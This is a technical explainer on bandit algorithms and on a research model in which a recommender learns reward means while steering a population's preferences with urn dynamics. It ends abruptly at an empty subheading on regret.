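# Explore-then-commit and Thompson sampling when recommendations change user preferences

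## What does it mean to learn users' preferences and shape them at the same time?

A recommender system chooses what to show users, such as films, headlines, restaurants or adverts. It usually has to learn what users like by showing them items and recording their reactions. Seeing those items can also change what users like, in which case the system is altering the preferences it is learning. Explore-then-commit and Thompson sampling are two standard algorithms for learning by trial, and both come from a theory that assumes users' preferences stay fixed. Researchers have more recently begun to study how well these algorithms perform when preferences change, and when somebody wants to change them.

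Suppose a video service has one slot on its front page and two series that could fill it, a cookery series (item 1) and a football series (item 2). Visitors come one at a time, and each sees one of the series and either likes it or does not. At the start, the service does not know what fraction of visitors would like either one. Its choices also affect who comes next, because a visitor who enjoys the cookery series may bring in others with the same taste, and a visitor who finds it dull may put them off. This influence is a complication if the service only wants likes, but if the makers of the cookery series are paying for the slot, it may be what they are paying for.

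### The ordinary problem

If recommendations didn't influence preferences, this would be a multi-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", whose lever a gambler pulls without knowing the odds. An *arm* is one of the options, here one of the two series. The *horizon*, T, is the number of visitors the service will have. A like counts as a reward of 1 and anything else as 0. A reward that takes only those two values is a *Bernoulli reward*, and the probability of a 1 is the arm's *reward mean*. If 60% of visitors would like the cookery series, its reward mean is 0.6.

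The service sees a reaction only to the series it showed. Slivkins (2019) points out in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* that an algorithm that always picks arm 1 cannot discover that arm 2 is better. So it has to use some visitors for *exploration*, showing an arm to learn about it, and the rest for *exploitation*, showing the arm that looks best so far. Lattimore and Szepesvári illustrate the dilemma in *Bandit Algorithms* (2020) with a gambler who has pulled each of two levers five times, averaging $4 from the left one and $2 from the right, and has ten pulls left. The left lever looks better, but the whole difference comes from a single $10 payout.

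*Regret* measures how much reward the learner loses by not knowing each arm's reward mean. It is the total reward that the best policy would collect on average, minus the total that the learner collects on average. A policy is a rule for choosing an arm given everything seen so far. Suppose the cookery series has a reward mean of 0.6 and the football series 0.5. Each showing of the football series then loses a tenth of a like on average, so 300 showings add up to a regret of 30 likes.

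A service often knows something about a user before it chooses a recommendation. This information is called *context*. In an example from Lattimore and Szepesvári, a customer who has just bought rock-climbing shoes is much more likely than others to want a harness. The simplest way to use context is to sort users into groups and run a separate bandit for each group. When the aim is to shape preferences, the relevant context is the user's *type*. A type 1 user prefers arm 1, a type 2 user prefers arm 2, and the recommender sees the type before it picks an arm. It then has four reward means to learn, b11, b12, b21 and b22, where b_ij is the probability that a type i user likes arm j. A user who prefers one arm may also like the other. For example, football fans might like the football series with probability 0.7 and the cookery series with probability 0.6.

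### Two ways to learn

Explore-then-commit does all its exploration first. The recommender shows each arm a set number of times and calculates the share of likes each received. It then shows the arm with the higher share to every later user, regardless of what they do.

The only thing to decide is how long the trial should last. Write g for the gap between the two reward means and n for the number of times the recommender tries each arm. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove an upper bound on the regret, which for two arms and rewards of 0 or 1 works out as

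ng + Tg·e^(−ng²).

The term ng is the expected number of likes lost during the trial, which shows the worse arm n times and loses an average of g likes each time. The other term is Tg, the expected loss from showing the worse arm to everybody, multiplied by an upper bound on the probability that the trial picks the worse arm. A longer trial raises the first term and lowers the second. With a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 visitors, the bound is lowest, at 56 lost likes, when the trial shows each arm about 460 times. With 100,000 visitors, the best trial shows each arm about 690 times, and the bound is 79. Each tenfold increase in visitors adds only about 23 lost likes to the bound, which is what it means for regret to grow in the order of log T.

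The calculation used both the horizon and the gap. A service may know roughly how many visitors to expect, but it would have little need for a trial if it already knew the gap. Lattimore and Szepesvári note that a trial length based on the horizon alone can still guarantee regret of order T^(2/3), which is much larger than log T when T is large.

William R. Thompson proposed the other algorithm, Thompson sampling, in 1933 for medical trials. He thought it cruel to keep assigning treatments without using the evidence that was accumulating about them. According to *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017), researchers then largely ignored the algorithm for decades, but companies including Microsoft, Google, LinkedIn and Netflix have since used it.

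Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for each arm, which records how plausible each possible value of the reward mean is. For Bernoulli rewards the convenient choice is the Beta distribution, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Beta(1, 1) is flat: every value is equally plausible. That makes it a natural starting point, as *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) explains. For each visitor the algorithm then does the following:

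1. It draws one random value for each arm from that arm's current distribution.
2. It shows the arm with the highest draw.
3. If the visitor likes the arm, it adds 1 to that arm's α. If not, it adds 1 to that arm's β.

Suppose the first three visitors all happen to see the cookery series, and that two like it and the third does not. Its distribution goes from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(2, 1), then Beta(3, 1), then Beta(3, 2). The last of these, the *posterior* after three reactions, has a mean of α/(α + β) = 3/5, or 0.6. It is very wide, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The football series, which nobody has seen, remains at Beta(1, 1). When the fourth visitor arrives, the football draw is higher than the cookery draw with probability 0.4, so the football series has a good chance of being shown. If 60 of 100 visitors had liked the cookery series, its posterior would be Beta(61, 41), with nearly the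 same mean but a standard deviation of about 0.05.

Thompson sampling has no separate trial period. It shows each arm with the probability that the arm is the best one, given the evidence so far, and it explores less as the evidence builds up. Russo and colleagues work through a case with three arms. Two of them have had 1,000 trials each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third has had five trials, with two successes. Thompson sampling picks them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. It avoids the second arm, which is almost certainly inferior, and keeps testing the third because little is known about it. A greedy algorithm, which always shows the arm with the highest estimate, would probably never return to the third arm.

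In the ordinary problem, where users do not change, both algorithms can hold regret to the order of log T. Explore-then-commit needs a well-chosen trial length to do this, while Thompson sampling does not need to know the gap or the horizon. Kaufmann and colleagues proved in 2012 that Thompson sampling's regret is optimal for Bernoulli rewards, a result restated in *Bandit algorithms for real-time data capture on large social medias* (2018). By contrast, *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) showed that for two arms with normally distributed rewards, any strategy that explores and then only exploits is suboptimal, even if it knows the gap, because log T has a larger multiplier in its regret. According to the lower bounds in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026), the smallest possible multiplier for explore-then-commit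 is four times as large when the strategy must handle any gap as when it is designed for a known one.

All of this holds for a fixed gap. If the gap can be arbitrarily small, no algorithm can guarantee regret below order √T, because telling two nearly equal arms apart takes many visitors.

### Collecting likes and shaping preferences

These results assume, as Lattimore and Szepesvári explain, that a learner's decisions today do not affect the choices and rewards available tomorrow. Recommender systems can violate this assumption even when nobody intends it. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) models such a case, in which a contextual bandit algorithm treats each user's preferences as fixed while its recommendations are changing them.

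Some researchers have therefore built the influence into the problem. In *Influential Bandits* (Sato and Ito, 2025), choosing one arm changes what the other arms will yield later, according to a matrix of interactions that the learner does not know. The learner still aims to collect as much reward as possible, which for the video service means as many likes as it can get.

A different aim is to raise the share of users who prefer a chosen item. Likes then matter only for their effect on the population's preferences. The two aims conflict when a football fan visits the service. The football series has a better chance of a like, but if the service wants a larger audience for cookery, that like may shift the population away from cookery. The service may do better to show the cookery series, even though this visitor is less likely to like it.

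In *Influencing Bandits*, Nadkarni, Manjunath and Moharir (2024) give a bandit algorithm the goal of shaping preferences, which to their knowledge nobody had done before. Their recommender has two arms and serves two types of user, and its goal is to maximise the share of type 1 users, the target type, in the population by the horizon. They are motivated by advertising, where the purpose is to persuade people to adopt a particular preference, so an algorithm that takes preferences as given ignores the advertiser's goal. In their model, a recommendation that a user likes strengthens the population's preference for that arm, and one that a user dislikes weakens it.

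Nadkarni and colleagues place their work close to an existing literature on opinion control, which uses control theory to move a social network towards a desired opinion. A recent example, *On personal recommendations in social networks* (2026), studies how people in a network respond to recommendations that all point towards one target. In that model, pushing the same recommendation at everybody more aggressively can be counterproductive, while a policy that adapts its recommendations over time reaches the target from any starting point. The analysis begins with a model of how people respond and looks for the best way to steer them. In the bandit setting, the recommender must also learn how people respond, in the form of the four reward means, while it steers them.

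Some researchers would restrict the pursuit of this aim. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues for limits on how far and how quickly a system may shift a person's preferences, whether the shift is intentional or a by-product of pursuing something else. It proposes a cap on each step and a budget for the total shift. The recommender in *Influencing Bandits* has no such limits and pushes preferences as hard as the model allows.

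### Shaping with unknown means

Both learning algorithms need little change when the aim is to shape preferences. The recommender keeps estimates of all four reward means or, for Thompson sampling, four Beta distributions. When a user arrives, it uses the rule that would be best for shaping if its current estimates, or its current random draws, were the true values, instead of looking for the arm with the highest mean.

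One part of the task is no harder than before, because Nadkarni and colleagues hold the four reward means constant and let only the proportions of the two types change. What the recommender learns about football fans in the first week is therefore still true in the last, although there may be fewer of them by then.

Learning takes time, and the population changes in the meantime. In the ordinary bandit problem, showing a visitor the worse arm loses the service a fraction of a like but does not affect who arrives next. In the shaping problem, every test also changes the population. If a user reacts the wrong way to an exploratory recommendation, the population shifts away from the target, and later users come from that changed population. Regret therefore has to measure lost movement towards the target type instead of lost likes.

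In one of the two population models that Nadkarni and colleagues study, the population's preferences also become harder to shift while the system learns, because each reaction moves them a little less than the one before. The researchers base this pattern on evidence that advertising brings diminishing returns. In their other model, each reaction can move preferences equally far throughout. In the first model, early visitors are therefore the most valuable for shaping preferences, but the recommender has the least information about them.

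This is a particular problem for explore-then-commit, which starts by showing both arms equally often, whatever the reactions, just when a well-chosen recommendation would do the most good. A longer trial makes the final choice more reliable, but by then users' preferences are harder to change. Nadkarni and colleagues turned to Thompson sampling partly because it can begin to favour the more promising arm after a handful of reactions. It still has the same problem at the very start, when it draws from four flat distributions and so chooses between the arms at random.

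## How does each recommendation change the users who arrive next?

Nadkarni and colleagues represent the population as an urn of balls in two colours, one for each type of user. The fraction of type 1 balls at step t, written z1(t), equals the fraction of type 1 users in the population, so the next user is of type 1 with probability z1(t) and of type 2 otherwise. The recommender shows that user an arm, the urn changes according to the user's reaction, and the following user comes from the changed urn.

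The matrix B contains the four reward means. In one of the paper's examples, (b11, b12, b21, b22) = (0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.6). With these values, cookery fans on the video service would like the cookery series with probability 0.9 and the football series with probability 0.4. Football fans would like the cookery series with probability 0.2 and the football series with probability 0.6.

The recommender shows arm 1 to a type 1 user with probability p, and arm 2 to a type 2 user with probability q. If p = q = 1, all users see their favourite, and if p = 1 and q = 0, everybody sees the cookery series. In the trial period of explore-then-commit, p = q = 0.5. The best values of p and q depend on B, and for this B they are both 1.

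### An urn that grows

In the decreasing-influence model, every reaction adds one ball to the urn. A like adds a ball of the type that prefers the arm on show, and a dislike adds a ball of the other type. That gives four cases:

- A type 1 user sees arm 1. With probability b11 the user likes it, which adds a type 1 ball. Otherwise the urn gains a type 2 ball.
- A type 1 user sees arm 2. With probability b12 the user likes it, which adds a type 2 ball. Otherwise the urn gains a type 1 ball.
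- A type 2 user sees arm 1. With probability b21 the user likes it, which adds a type 1 ball. Otherwise the urn gains a type 2 ball.
- A type 2 user sees arm 2. With probability b22 the user likes it, which adds a type 2 ball. Otherwise the urn gains a type 1 ball.

The new ball's colour depends only on the arm and the reaction. The user's type affects the colour only by setting the chance of a like. A football fan who is bored by the football series therefore helps the cookery series as much as a cookery fan who enjoys the cookery series.

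Influence decreases because the urn keeps growing. In an urn with 50 balls of each type, adding one type 1 ball raises the type 1 share from 50/100 to 51/101, about 0.5 percentage points. In an evenly split urn of 1,000 balls, it raises the share by about 0.05 percentage points.

### An urn of fixed size

In the constant-influence model the number of balls never changes, but a ball can change colour. This happens when users react against their type, by disliking their own favourite or liking the other arm. One ball of the user's own type then switches to the other type:

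- A type 1 user sees arm 1. A dislike, with probability 1 − b11, turns one type 1 ball into a type 2 ball. A like changes nothing.
- A type 1 user sees arm 2. A like, with probability b12, turns one type 1 ball into a type 2 ball. A dislike changes nothing.
- A type 2 user sees arm 1. A like, with probability b21, turns one type 2 ball into a type 1 ball. A dislike changes nothing.
- A type 2 user sees arm 2. A dislike, with probability 1 − b22, turns one type 2 ball into a type 1 ball. A like changes nothing.

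Nadkarni and colleagues describe this rule in their section on constant influence, and their theorem about the model follows from it. The wording and the formula they use when first defining the model both give different rules. Under that formula, for instance, a cookery fan who disliked the football series would increase the number of football fans.

In an urn of 100 balls, each switch moves the type 1 share by one percentage point, whether it comes from the tenth user or the ten-thousandth.

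### The expected path

Two probabilities are enough to predict how the population moves on average. The first, d1, is the probability that a type 1 arrival causes an update against type 1, either by disliking arm 1 or by liking arm 2:

d1 = p(1 − b11) + (1 − p)b12.

The other, d2, is the probability that a type 2 arrival causes an update towards type 1, either by disliking arm 2 or by liking arm 1:

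d2 = q(1 − b22) + (1 − q)b21.

In the example with p = q = 1, d1 is 0.1 and d2 is 0.4. During an explore-then-commit trial with the same B, d1 would be 0.25 and d2 would be 0.3.

In the growing urn, a type 1 arrival adds a type 1 ball with probability 1 − d1, and a type 2 arrival adds one with probability d2. The average number of type 1 balls added in a step is therefore z1(1 − d1) + (1 − z1)d2. To keep the share where it is, the average would have to be z1, and the excess over z1 is d2 − (d1 + d2)z1. In the fixed urn, the number of type 1 balls rises by one with probability (1 − z1)d2 and falls by one with probability z1·d1. The difference between those two is again d2 − (d1 + d2)z1. So in both models

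expected change in z1 = (d2 − (d1 + d2)z1) / N,

where N is the number of balls after the update. If the urn starts with N0 balls, N is N0 + t + 1 in the growing urn and always N0 in the fixed one.

The expected change is zero when z1 equals d2/(d1 + d2), which is the limit in both models. In the example, this is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. At that point, 80 of every 100 visitors are cookery fans and 20 are football fans. On average, 8 of the cookery fans dislike the cookery series and 8 of the football fans dislike the football series, so the effects cancel. The starting share does not affect the limit, so a population that began with 90% cookery fans would drift down to 80%.

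Each step closes a fraction (d1 + d2)/N of the remaining distance to the limit. Write L for the limit. Treating time as continuous, Nadkarni and colleagues get

z1(t) = L + (z1(0) − L)(1 + t/N0)^−(d1+d2)

for decreasing influence, and

z1(t) = L + (z1(0) − L)e^(−t(d1+d2)/N0)

for constant influence. Here are both paths for the example, starting from 100 balls and a type 1 share of 0.5:

| Users served | Decreasing influence | Constant influence |
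|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 0.588 | 0.618 |
| 200 | 0.627 | 0.690 |
| 500 | 0.678 | 0.775 |
| 1,000 | 0.710 | 0.798 |
| 10,000 | 0.770 | 0.800 |

Both urns move toward the limit at almost the same speed at first, but the growing urn then falls behind. The fixed urn comes within one percentage point of the limit after about 680 users, while the growing urn takes about 89,900. Halving the remaining distance always takes about 139 users in the fixed urn. In the growing urn of this example, the number of balls has to quadruple to halve the distance, which takes 300 users at the start and 3,300 after the first 1,000 users.

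The two formulas also imply that, as long as the policy stays the same, the growing urn's expected share after t users equals the fixed urn's after N0·ln(1 + t/N0) users, for any B. If both urns start with 100 balls, 1,000 users change the expected share in the growing urn as much as 240 do in the fixed one, and 10,000 users change it only as much as 462 do.

The limits are the same because influence fades slowly enough that the population can always move further, given enough users. The growing urn's steps are proportional to 1/(N0 + 1), 1/(N0 + 2) and so on, and the sum of those fractions has no upper bound. Nadkarni and colleagues find the equal limits counterintuitive, since they expected hardening preferences to leave the population short of where constant influence would take it. With a horizon of 1,000 users, the growing urn in the example does end 9 percentage points short.

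### Single runs

The formulas describe an average over many runs, but a recommender runs only once. Nadkarni and colleagues simulated the growing urn with the example's B and found that a single run could differ substantially from the predicted path, although the average of even a few runs followed it closely.

A single run of a growing urn need not end at a predictable share. The model is a variant of Pólya's urn, in which each draw adds another ball of the colour drawn. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, explains that the share of each colour in Pólya's urn settles at a random value. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The recommender's urn becomes Pólya's urn if d1 and d2 are both zero, because every user then adds a ball of their own type. Both would be zero if users of each type always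 liked their favourite and the recommender always showed it to them. Early luck would then decide the final share, and the recommender would not affect its average.

Even a small chance of adding the other colour removes this randomness in the long run. Pemantle gives the example of Friedman's urn, where each colour's share tends to one half even if each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and only one of the other. In the recommender's urn, the share likewise settles at a fixed value, d2/(d1 + d2), if d1 and d2 are both positive.

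To prove this, Nadkarni and colleagues use a result that Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro published in 1951, about procedures that move a number towards a target using noisy measurements. The growing urn has the right form:

z1(t+1) = z1(t) + a(t)·[d2 − (d1 + d2)z1(t) + noise], with a(t) = 1/(N0 + t + 1).

The noise is the difference between what one user does and what the average user would do, so its average is zero. The share converges to the limit with probability 1 if the step sizes a(t) meet two conditions. Their sum must be infinite, so that the share can reach the limit from any starting point. The sum of their squares must be finite, which restricts the total effect of the noise. Step sizes of 1/(N0 + t + 1) meet both conditions.

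Pemantle sketches why the share approaches a limit. The accumulated noise converges, so the noise still to come eventually becomes too small to move the share far. The average pull towards the limit is then stronger than the noise in any region away from it, so the share must leave each such region and eventually stop returning.

Statisticians had already studied the same urn model for clinical trials. Zhang, in *Adaptive Allocation Theory in Clinical Trials*, reviews a 1978 design by Wei and Durham in which the colour of a ball drawn from an urn decides each patient's treatment. A success adds a ball for that treatment and a failure adds one for the alternative. This is the decreasing-influence model with p = q = 1, and Zhang gives the same limit. Zhang also reports that the random error of a single run shrinks in proportion to 1/√t and follows a bell curve, provided that the two failure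 probabilities add up to more than 0.5. In the example they add up to exactly 0.5, so the result does not apply. A calculation from the update rule gives a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points after 1,000 users and 0.9 after 10,000, so the error still shrinks, but a little more slowly than 1/√t.

In the fixed urn, the step size is always 1/N0, so the sum of the squared steps is infinite. Kumar, Borkar and Shetty (2018), in *Non-asymptotic Error Bounds For Constant Stepsize Stochastic Approximation For Tracking Mobile Agents*, explain that a constant step generally gives, at best, a stable pattern of fluctuation, which stays close to the target if the step is small. They add that constant steps can follow a moving target. A recommender moves the target whenever it changes its policy. If it corrects a mistake after 10,000 users, the fixed urn responds as quickly as it would have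 on the first day, while the growing urn hardly responds.

The size of the fluctuations follows from an urn model that Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest devised in 1907 to study a problem in the physics of heat (*Nonequilibrium dynamics of urn models*). *Multivariate Krawtchouk polynomials and composition birth and death processes* (Griffiths, 2016) analyses a version in which randomly picked balls change colour with unequal probabilities. Each ball then behaves independently of the others, and in the long run the number of balls of one colour has a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N0 tosses of a biased coin. The constant-influence model works the same way, with the probability of heads equal to d2/(d1 + d2). In the example, the type 1 share of a 100-ball urn has a long-run standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 percentage points, so it keeps fluctuating between roughly 72%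 and 88%, however many users arrive. With 10,000 balls the standard deviation would be 0.4 points, but moving the population would take 100 times as many users.

Nadkarni and colleagues say that the voter model inspired their constant-influence model, but the two behave very differently. *Reality Inspired Voter Models* (Redner, 2018) describes the classic version, in which a randomly chosen voter adopts the opinion of a random neighbour, and this repeats until everybody agrees. The average share of each opinion stays constant, so an opinion that starts with 30% of the voters has a 30% chance of taking over. For 100 voters who all know one another and start evenly split, Redner's formula gives an average of about 6,900 updates to reach agreement.

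In the recommender's urn, users respond to what the recommender shows them, not to each other. As long as d1 and d2 are both positive, some users of each type keep switching to the other. The average share moves towards the limit, and the users never settle permanently on one type. In the example, the long-run chance that all 100 balls are of type 1 at a given moment is about 2 in 10 billion.

### Restaurant reviews and repeated polls

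Nadkarni and colleagues illustrate decreasing influence with Yelp, where customers review restaurants. Reviews affect where later customers want to eat, and the more reviews a restaurant has, the less a new one can change its average rating. Each new reaction likewise has less effect as the urn grows, but a review site keeps a separate average for each restaurant. The urn has a single tally, in which a complaint about one arm always counts as support for the other. In the model, a diner disappointed by both restaurants in town cannot lower the standing of both. The urn also gives old reactions full weight forever, whereas people reading reviews may pay more attention to recent ones. If they do, influence would not fade as far as the model predicts.

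A tracking poll that repeatedly questions the same panel illustrates constant influence. Each ball can represent a panel member, and a change of colour a change of mind. Nobody joins or leaves, which suits a panel better than the audience of a video service. But the model gives all members of a type the same chance of changing their minds, whether at their first interview or their fiftieth. It also assumes that members do not talk to each other and that enjoying their favourite never makes them more loyal to it.

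Researchers have added some of these features to the voter model. In one version that Redner reviews, voters differ in how readily they change their minds, and a small group of very stubborn voters can make it almost certain that everyone will come to agree with them, even if most voters started on the other side. In another, a confident voter has to meet opposition twice before switching. Redner warns that nobody has calibrated these models to real social data.

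Nadkarni and colleagues suggest a simpler adjustment to their fixed urn, letting it change only with probability β at each step. This multiplies d1 and d2 by β, so the population moves more slowly towards the same limit.

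## What would the recommender do if it knew the reward means?

A recommender that already knew the four reward means, perhaps from data collected earlier, would have nothing to learn, so it could use every visitor to shift the population's preferences. Explore-then-commit applies the same rule to its estimates of the means, and Thompson sampling applies it to random draws.

In the growing urn, type 1 gains a ball whenever somebody likes the cookery series (arm 1) or dislikes the football series (arm 2). Suppose a cookery fan arrives. Showing the cookery series adds a type 1 ball with probability b11, and showing the football series adds one with probability 1 − b12. The recommender should therefore show arm 1 to a type 1 user exactly when

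b11 > 1 − b12.

If a football fan arrives, the football series adds a type 1 ball with probability 1 − b22, the chance of a dislike, and the cookery series adds one with probability b21. The recommender should show arm 2 to a type 2 user exactly when

1 − b22 > b21.

If the two sides are equal, either arm is optimal. The same inequalities apply to the fixed urn. When a cookery fan arrives there, the recommender can only lose a ball, with probability 1 − b11 or b12 depending on the arm, and choosing the arm with the smaller probability gives the first inequality again.

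Nadkarni and colleagues describe the rule for type 1 users as showing them arm 1 if they like it more than they dislike arm 2. Rearranging the two inequalities gives a shorter rule that covers both types. The recommender adds up the user's chances of liking each arm, then shows arm 1 if the sum is above 1 and arm 2 if it is below, regardless of which arm the user prefers. People who like most things see the cookery series because they will probably like it, while people who dislike most things see the football series because they will probably dislike it, and a dislike of football counts in favour of cookery.

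### Four populations

Nadkarni and colleagues illustrate the rule with four matrices, chosen so that the rule picks a different policy for each. The table gives the long-run type 1 share, d2/(d1 + d2), under each policy. In every row, the policy the rule picks has the highest share.

| (b11, b12, b21, b22) | Everyone sees their own type's arm | Everyone sees arm 1 | Everyone sees arm 2 | Everyone sees the other type's arm |
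|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| (0.9, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7) | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| (0.7, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| (0.7, 0.1, 0.6, 0.6) | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

With the first matrix, cookery fans have a sum of 1.3 and football fans a sum of 0.8, so the recommender shows each group its favourite series. Showing football fans the football series promotes cookery better than showing them the cookery series, because four in ten of them dislike the football series and only two in ten would like the cookery series.

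The second matrix changes only the football fans, who now like the cookery series with probability 0.6 and the football series with probability 0.7. Each group's two probabilities sum to 1.3, and everybody sees the cookery series.

In the third population both sums are 0.8, and the recommender shows everybody the football series because it creates cookery fans by disappointing people. If the recommender showed everybody cookery instead, the long-run share of cookery fans would be 50% rather than 83%.

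The fourth matrix gives the oddest result. Cookery fans, whose sum is 0.8, see the football series, which they like with probability 0.1. Football fans like both series with probability 0.6, so their sum is 1.2 and they see the cookery series. Nobody sees a series they like more than the other, yet the long-run share is 86%, against 57% if everyone saw their own type's series. In a growing urn that starts with 100 balls, evenly split, the expected share after 1,000 users would be about 79% under the rule and 56% if everyone saw their own type's series.

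This is because even cookery fans often dislike the cookery series. If the recommender shows it to 100 of them, 30 on average dislike it, and each dislike counts for football. If it shows them the football series, only 10 on average like it. In the growing urn, the other 90 each add a type 1 ball. In the fixed urn, those 90 dislikes change nothing, but the football series is still safer to show to cookery fans.

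With this approach, only about 17 of every 100 visitors like what they see once the fourth population has reached its limit. About 69 of the same 100 would if each saw their own type's series.

Two misprints could confuse anyone who checks the rule against the paper. The last line of the rule's proof has 1 − b21 + b22 instead of 1 − b21 − b22. A figure caption gives the wrong policy for the matrix (0.7, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5), in which football fans see the cookery series. The rule shows them the football series, which raises the limit from 67% to 83%.

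### From the next user to the horizon

Nadkarni and colleagues call a policy optimal if it maximises the expected increase in type 1 users at the next step. They prove that the rule is optimal by using the fact that the expected increase is linear in p and in q, so the best value of each is 0 or 1. They also prove that the rule gives the highest limit of any fixed policy. The limit, d2/(d1 + d2), rises when d1 falls or d2 rises. Since d1 depends only on p and d2 only on q, the recommender can choose p to minimise d1 and q to maximise d2.

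Neither result covers a policy that changes over time, or a horizon of, say, 1,000 users. In an appendix, Nadkarni and colleagues treat it as true by definition that the optimal policy's path stays above every other policy's path. But their definition covers only the next step, and the choice that is best for that step can lead to worse results later.

*Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) gives an example from a different problem, where the recommender wants likes, cannot see a visitor's type and loses the visitor at the first dislike. Half the visitors like category 1 with probability 0.95 and category 2 with probability 0.79. For the other half, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.81. A short-sighted recommender, which maximizes the chance of the next like, always shows category 2 and collects about 4 likes per visitor. Showing only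 category 1 collects about 9.6, because the half who enjoy it stay for an average of 19 likes. Keinan and Ben-Porat prove that the ratio of the best policy's likes to the short-sighted policy's can be arbitrarily large.

Nothing like this can happen in the urn. The argument is not in the paper but follows from its equations, by working backwards from the last user. Let z be the type 1 share just before that user arrives. The expected final share is

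z(1 − d1/N) + (1 − z)d2/N,

where N is again the number of balls after the update. Whatever z is, this is largest when d1 is as small as possible and d2 as large as possible, which is what the rule achieves. Write d1* and d2* for those values. The expected final share under the rule is then

d2*/N + (1 − (d1* + d2*)/N)z.

This is linear in z and never decreases as z grows if the urn has at least two balls, because d1* + d2* cannot exceed 2.

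One user earlier, only the average of z matters, because the line is straight. A higher average is never worse, because the line does not slope downwards. So the recommender should again maximise the expected next share, which the rule does. This gives another straight line that does not slope downwards, so the same reasoning applies to each earlier user, back to the first. The rule therefore maximises the expected type 1 share at every finite horizon, in both urns. A policy that also used the current share, the history or the number of users left could not beat it.

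With the fourth matrix and a fixed urn of 100 balls, the expected final share of type 1 users is 0.006 + 0.993z with one user to go and about 0.012 + 0.986z with two, where z is their current share. An extra percentage point of type 1 users now therefore adds 0.993 points to the expected final share with one user to go, and about half a point with 100 to go. The effect shrinks as the number of remaining users grows but stays positive, so the recommender has no reason to give up type 1 users now in the hope of gaining more later.

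The linear update also gives the exact expected path under a fixed policy, without treating time as continuous. Zhang (2024), in *A stochastic algorithm approach for the elephant random walk with applications*, writes this path as a product for the clinical-trial version of the growing urn. For the fourth population after 1,000 users, the exact and continuous-time values differ by less than 0.01 percentage points.

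For the growing urn, the rule also maximises the chance that the type 1 share reaches 75%, or any other level, by the horizon. This result is stronger because it covers single runs as well as averages. It holds because the rule makes adding a type 1 ball as likely as possible at each step, and an extra type 1 ball never lowers that chance. Each user adds at most one type 1 ball, so an urn that is one ahead of another can at worst be level with it a step later.

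Operations researchers call an optimum *myopic* if you can find it by solving a one-off problem. *Myopic Solutions of Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Sobel, 1981) gives sufficient conditions for an optimum to be myopic. *Myopic Solutions of Affine Dynamic Models* adds other conditions and applies them to firms that compete through advertising.

Other models of persuasion have no such shortcut. In *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization* (Hązła, Jin and colleagues, 2019), each person has opinions on several topics, and a campaign sends everybody the same messages. People who on balance agree with a message move towards it, and people who disagree move towards its opposite, so an unwelcome message backfires much as a disliked series does in the urn. The campaign that wins over the most people in the long run first gathers the largest group it can around some other position,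 and only then moves that group towards its goal. Finding this group is computationally hard, even approximately and even for a campaigner who knows everybody's opinions. The urn is easier because a single number describes the population and a higher number is always at least as good.

### What the rule takes for granted

The recommender has to see each user's type before choosing an arm. This doesn't matter for the second and third matrices, since everybody sees the same series anyway. For the other two, a recommender that knew the means but not the types would have to treat everyone alike. Its best fixed policy would reach 67% instead of 80% for the first matrix and 80% instead of 86% for the fourth.

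The case for disliked recommendations depends most on the assumption that a dislike of one arm always helps the other. If dislikes had no effect, the football series could only win support for football, and the recommender would show everybody the cookery series whatever the means were. Now suppose that, in the fixed urn, a dislike that should change a ball's colour does so only with probability w, while likes work as before. In the fourth population, showing a cookery fan the cookery series then loses a type 1 ball with probability 0.3w, and showing the football series loses one with probability 0.1, so the football series is better only if w is above one third. For the football fans of the third population, w has to be above 0.6.

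The model also has no way for users to leave. The horizon is T users whatever the recommender shows them, even in the fourth population, where about 83 of every 100 visitors eventually dislike what they see. *Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) lets dissatisfied users leave for good, so the recommender's choices affect how long it has an audience. Nadkarni and colleagues accept that showing people things they dislike could turn them against the recommender itself, and in an extension of the model they add a rival recommender and let users choose between the two.

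Finally, the tactic depends on users not seeing through it. In the model, the reward means are constants, so a cookery fan reacts to the football series in the same way whether or not they suspect that the service is showing it to put them off. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, found that people change their reactions depending on what they believe about an algorithm. They gave 750 participants a music player and varied what they told them about how it learned. Participants who heard that it mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as those who heard that it mainly used listening time. Nearly half of the participants reported similar behaviour on real platforms, and some said they ignored content they liked to avoid getting too much of it. If users behave like this, the reward means depend on what they think the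 recommender is doing, and a policy based on the old values may push the population the wrong way.

Users who notice the influence could also resist it by not engaging. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a user whose opinion drifts back towards its starting point whenever they ignore a recommendation. If the starting opinion, the current opinion and the recommendation all carry equal weight, a user who clicks on everything ends up halfway between their starting opinion and the one the platform keeps recommending. A user who clicks less and less, and eventually stops, returns to their starting opinion. The urn has nothing that pulls users back towards their starting preferences.

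## What should count as regret when early choices change later users?

A recommender that does not know the mean rewards will sometimes show the wrong arm. Each mistake immediately lowers the chance that this user's reaction raises the number of type 1 users, and it causes further losses later by changing the population. A measure of regret can include or exclude these later losses, and the choice can change which of two policies looks better.

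### Scoring one decision at a time

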